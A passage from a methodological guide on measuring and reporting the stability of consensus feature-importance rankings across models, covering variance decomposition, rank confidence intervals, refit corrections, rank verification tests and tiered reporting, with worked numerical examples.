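| Sechidis and colleagues | 0.85 | −4.00 |
| Hamer and Dupont | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When both runs select all ten copies, the first three measures count one piece of shared information ten times. When only one run selects them, Sechidis and colleagues' measure adds a positive covariance for each pair of copies, and its value falls without limit as the number of copies grows.

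Hamer and Dupont measure stability by matching importance instead of counting features. They pair the importance in one run with that of identical or correlated features in the other, and multiply each matched amount by the correlation, so 0.7 units matched at a correlation of 0.6 contribute 0.42. An algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total, and the stability is this total divided by the total importance in one run. Ten copies that together have the importance of one feature therefore count as one feature. The formula doesn't subtract a chance level and its values can't be negative, so random selections average above zero.

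## How should a consensus ranking and its stability be reported?

A report on a consensus ranking should let readers check how much the models agree and whether another reasonable analysis would change the order. To allow this, the analyst has to make some decisions before calculating any importance scores and publish more detail than a single list.

### Decisions to make in advance

The report should begin with the question that the ranking answers. An earlier section distinguished what a model relies on from what predicts the outcome in the world. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) adds a third target, the learner, meaning a training algorithm and the models it tends to produce. The target determines which errors matter. An auditor of one deployed model has to allow for noise in the test cases and in the importance calculation. A claim about a learner must also allow for variation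 from retraining, and a claim about the world must allow for biases that retraining doesn't reveal.

The analyst should then set a minimum accuracy for the models before seeing the importance scores. Otherwise, the analyst could adjust the minimum until a favoured feature ranks first. In the freight study by Balfaqih and Arief, the more accurate models relied more on quantity, price and weight, so a higher minimum would have moved the consensus towards those features.

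The same reasoning applies to the rescaling, the cutoff k and the rule for grouping correlated features. *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable* (2026), a study of multi-year field trials, fixed its main analysis in advance and labelled all later checks as additions. It also warns that different agreement measures describe different aspects of an explanation, so several high values are not repeated confirmations of one result.

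### The table, the ranks and the pairs

The full table of models and features, with each model's accuracy, is the most useful thing to publish. Readers can then apply a different consensus rule. Arslan and colleagues showed with decision trees that results from the single best model are a poor substitute. On one bank dataset, the best tree's feature ranking even correlated negatively (−0.22) with the ranking from the best 10,000 trees.

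If the table is too large to print, the report can show how often each feature took each rank and put the full table in a data file. It should also give, for each pair of leading features, the share of models that rank one above the other. These shares distinguish a narrow but consistent lead from an even split, and five leading features have only ten pairs to report.

Means and standard deviations can only limit these shares. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) proves that if two features have independent scores, then

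probability that the order reverses ≤ (σ₁² + σ₂²) / (μ₁ − μ₂)²

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of their scores. With means of 0.30 and 0.20 and standard deviations of 0.03, the limit is 18%. The true probability could be far lower, and the limit may fail for correlated features because their scores are rarely independent. Counting the models directly avoids both problems.

Any summary of agreement should match the claim it supports. The freight models' rankings of all 47 features had correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 with each other because most features barely mattered in any of the models, but their top fives often differed.

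### Repeating the ranking

The analyst should repeat the ranking with a second rescaling and a second k, because either can change which feature ranks first. Leaving out one model family at a time shows whether the result depends on a single type of algorithm. The table shows the results of this check for the raw averages in Rudin and colleagues' credit data, where each of the four models belongs to a different family.

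| Family left out | External risk estimate | Revolving debt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.090 | 1.095 |
| Boosted trees | 1.060 | 1.117 |
| Support vector machine | 1.070 | 1.087 |
| Logistic regression | 1.113 | 1.050 |
| Additive risk model | 1.117 | 1.127 |

Revolving debt ranks first unless the logistic regression is left out. It also loses its lead after sum or maximum scaling, as shown earlier. A fair report would say that the order of these two features depends on one model and on how the scores are scaled.

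### Separating the sources of variation

Such checks show that a ranking changes, but not how much of the change comes from seeds, data samples, model families or explanation methods. A crossed design can separate these sources. The analyst trains every family on every resample, repeats each combination with several seeds, and applies every explanation method to every model.

Many studies vary only the explanation method or only the model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) points out that earlier work compared explanation methods on a fixed model, while its own experiments fix the method and vary the model. Neither design can show whether methods disagree more for some models than for others.

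In the following example, an analyst trains three model families on the same three resamples. Each cell contains the importance of feature A minus that of feature B, in percentage points of accuracy. Subtracting removes anything that raises both scores equally and leaves only variation that can change their order.

| Family | Resample 1 | Resample 2 | Resample 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
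| Random forest | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Neural network | 0 | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| Mean | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The variance splits as follows:

1. For each cell, calculate the remainder, which is the cell minus its row mean and its column mean, plus the overall mean. The squared remainders add up to 6. Dividing by (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4 gives a variance of 1.5.
2. The family means have a variance of 16. The remainders contribute 1.5/3 = 0.5 of this, which leaves 15.5 for families.
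3. The resample means have a variance of 1. Subtracting the same 0.5 leaves 0.5 for resamples.

Families therefore account for 15.5 of the total of 17.5, or 89%. The residual of 1.5 combines seed variation with differences in how the families respond to each resample. Repeating every cell with new seeds would separate the two. If the variance between seeds within a cell were 1.0, the other 0.5 would come from the differences in response.

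The split also shows what further work would help. With F families and R resamples,

variance of A's mean lead = 15.5/F + 0.5/R + 1.5/(FR)

For the table this is 5.5, so A's mean lead of 2 points has a standard error of 2.3. Using 30 resamples instead of three would hardly change the standard error, but using 12 families instead of three would reduce it to 1.2. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) uses the same approach to plan how many seeds and test maps to use for trained agents. It also gives confidence intervals for the variance components. Such intervals matter here because three families allow only a rough estimate.

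The calculation treats the families as a random sample of those the analyst could have used. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on ratings by language models, notes that models can also be treated as fixed, in which case the conclusion covers only the models in the study. If the three families are fixed, the 15.5 no longer counts as error and the standard error falls to 0.6. A's average lead is then more certain, but the neural network still relies more on B. Explanation methods should usually be treated as fixed too, because permutation importance and LOCO measure different things, so their disagreement is not just noise.

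### What studies of variation have found

The largest source of instability differs between studies. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) found that new seeds for the model changed importance scores a great deal, while new seeds for the explanation method changed them only slightly. In *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026), a study of heat stress in corals, neural networks selected features with a stability of 0.00 to 0.06 across seeds, where 0 is the level of random selection. Across training samples with the same seed, the stability was 0.13 to 0.30. Reporting only the variation across samples would have hidden the greater instability across seeds.

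van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, examined scores for how well a written description predicts the activity of a component inside a language model. In one test, the random choice of example texts accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, and the network architecture that the scores were meant to compare accounted for less than 7%. Average scores looked fairly stable, but the ten highest-scoring components often overlapped no more than chance between two sets of examples. They varied the conditions in separate experiments, however, so their split doesn't show how the conditions interact.

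An incomplete design can also assign variation to the wrong source. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, 162 feature pairs had an unstable order when each seed used a new train-test split, and 102 did when the data stayed fixed. The paper concludes that about 63% of the instability comes from the models and the rest from the test set. But the new splits also changed the training data, so the remaining 37% can't be due to the test set alone. The 63% is also a ratio of pair counts, so it doesn't measure a share of variance.

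### Confidence intervals for ranks

A mean rank of 2.9 doesn't show which ranks the data can rule out. Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, calculate an interval for each feature's true rank, meaning the rank it would have with unlimited data for the importance calculation. The method starts from a table with one row per observation, or per retrained model, and one column per feature:

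1. For every pair of features, run a paired t-test in each direction on the differences between their columns.
2. Adjust for the number of tests with Holm's procedure, which compares the smallest p-value with α divided by the number of tests, the next with α divided by one fewer, and so on until a test fails.
3. Count the significant results for each feature.

With 1 as the most important rank and p features, the interval runs from

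1 + number of features significantly more important than j

to

p − number of features significantly less important than j

Suppose the tests show that age is more important than debt, and that age, income and debt are all more important than region, but the other comparisons are inconclusive. The rank intervals are then 1–2 for age, 1–3 for income, 2–3 for debt and 4 for region. With 95% intervals, the probability that all four contain the true ranks is at least 95%. The candidates for the top k are the features whose intervals include rank k or better. Here, either age or income could be the most important feature.

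In simulations with a target of 90%, all the intervals contained the true ranks almost 100% of the time, so they were wider than necessary. A simple bootstrap, which takes the range of ranks across resamples, did not always reach the target. The test-based method can need a lot of data because 12 features require 132 tests, and at α = 0.05 the smallest p-value must be below 0.0004.

These intervals describe the true rank on average over the rows. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, a later paper on leaderboards of AI models, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) also predict the rank a competitor would have on a new task. The same calculation could predict a feature's rank in a new model, with features as the competitors and models as the tasks. With 30 models whose own rankings are exact, an 80% prediction interval runs from the third-lowest to the 28th-lowest of the feature's ranks. Adding models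 does not steadily narrow this interval. The 80% coverage is guaranteed only if the new model comes from the same distribution as the others, which is hard to defend for a hand-picked set.

*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) distinguishes intervals for one competitor from intervals that must hold for all competitors at once. An interval for a single feature is enough to judge whether that feature, chosen in advance, is in the top five, but a claim about the whole order needs intervals that hold for all features at once.

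### Refitting the learner

Neuhof and Benjamini also applied their method to random forests trained repeatedly on COMPAS data, with one row per forest. The tests treat the rows as independent, but the forests' training sets came from the same dataset.

Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, studied this problem for permutation importance. They retrain the model on m resamples, average the m importance scores, and estimate the variance of the average as

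(1/m + n₂/n₁) · s²

where s² is the variance of the scores between refits, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of training and test cases. The usual formula has only 1/m. The extra term is a rough correction for shared data. With 15 refits and 63.2% of the cases used for training, it makes the standard error 3.1 times as large.

Without the correction, 95% intervals contained the learner's expected importance in 21% to 68% of cases, depending on the model and the data. With the correction, they contained it in 59% to 99% of cases. Molnar and colleagues recommend about 15 refits, because many more make the intervals too narrow without adding information. In the COMPAS example, going from 10 to 40 forests halves the uncorrected standard error. With a correction of 600/3,000 (test cases over training cases), the standard error would fall by only 13%.

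They also reanalysed data on 918 heart patients. A single random forest ranked cholesterol and the resting electrocardiogram near the top, whereas the average over 15 refits ranked sex and a measurement from an exercise test there. Only the type of chest pain and the slope of a segment of the electrocardiogram had intervals that excluded zero. A careful report would name those two features and leave the rest unordered.

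The correction is only a partial solution. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found that nominal 95% cross-validation intervals for a model's performance contained the true value about 55% of the time, and about 76% with a similar correction.

### Testing neighbouring features

Like the top-k tests described earlier, a test of the leading feature must account for the analyst having picked it for its high score. Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker (2025), in *Gaussian Rank Verification*, explain that testing the leader against the runner-up at level α/2 is enough if the scores are normally distributed with equal variances. This fails when the variances are unequal, because a third-place feature with a very noisy score could be the true leader. They developed a test that also covers unequal variances.

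Goldwasser and Hooker applied a test for confirming feature ranks to sampled SHAP values for single predictions. Across 60 combinations of dataset, method and error limit, the rate of false claims never exceeded the limit. The test usually confirmed more ranks than Neuhof and Benjamini's approach with Holm's procedure. Even so, at α = 0.05 it could not confirm the top feature for more than a quarter of the cases in the German credit data.

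They also estimate how many samples are needed to separate two features:

n = (z / difference in means)² · (σ₁² + σ₂²)

where z is 1.96 for α = 0.05. If two features have mean scores of 0.12 and 0.10 and each score has a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs, the answer is about 192 runs. The analyst can't simply add runs until the ordinary test succeeds, since repeated testing raises the chance of a false result.

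Comparing features by their number of first places requires a test for counts. Hung and Fithian developed one in 2019, according to *Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure* (2025). In the example with 30 classifiers, B has seven first places and A1, one of the runners-up, has four. If the two were equally likely to win each of these 11 votes, B would have a 27% chance of getting at least seven. Doubling this, because B was selected for having the most first places, gives a p-value of 0.55. B would have needed ten of the 11 votes for a p-value below 0.05. The test assumes independent votes, so the evidence is even weaker when the classifiers are trained on the same data.

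### Reporting a fragmented result

A misleading summary of that example would read, "B is the most important feature across models." With some further invented details about the same classifiers, a better paragraph would be:

> The 30 classifiers did not agree on a most important feature. Twelve were tree ensembles, nine were linear models and nine were neural networks, and all exceeded the minimum accuracy set in advance. By mean absolute SHAP value, B ranked first in 7 of 30 (23%), more often than any other single feature. Its rank varied from 1 to 11, with a median of 4. Three near-duplicate measurements, A1, A2 and A3, together ranked first in 12. B ranked above A1 in 16 classifiers and below it in 14. Six of B's first places came from tree ensembles. Among the other 18 classifiers, A1 led with four first places, and B had one. A1 also led in top-3 votes, by 14 to 12. These results do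 not establish an order between B and the A measurements.

A single list with ties can serve readers who need a simple ranking, such as a doctor who is choosing which tests to order and can't work with a table of 30 models. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) makes the similar point that, when attributions are uncertain, a coarser ranking in tiers may hold even if some neighbouring features can't be separated.

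To form tiers, the analyst first decides what counts as enough support for an order, such as two-thirds of the models or a significant test. A boundary between tiers is allowed only if every feature above it has enough support against every feature below it. Suppose each of A1, A2, A3 and B ranks above each of the other eight features in at least 20 of the 30 classifiers, and no other boundary qualifies. The list is then:

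| Tier | Features |
|---|---|
| 1 (tied) | A (three near-duplicate measurements), B |
| 2 (tied) | C, D, E, F, G, H, I, J |

Listing the features within a tier alphabetically avoids suggesting a ranking among them. In the electrospinning study, the two-thirds rule would put concentration in the first tier and flow rate, voltage and distance in the second.

A partial order that requires less than unanimity can contain cycles, but tiers can't if the threshold is above one half. If most models rank A above B, B above C and C above A, no boundary can separate the three, so they share a tier. However, tiers can hide a supported order. In the example with rank intervals, age is significantly more important than debt, but both share the first tier with income because income can't be separated from either. A note below the list can report such pairs.

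If the doctor can order only one test from the first tier, they can choose by cost or convenience. The report should then give that as the reason, because the models don't show that the chosen test is more important than the others in the tier.
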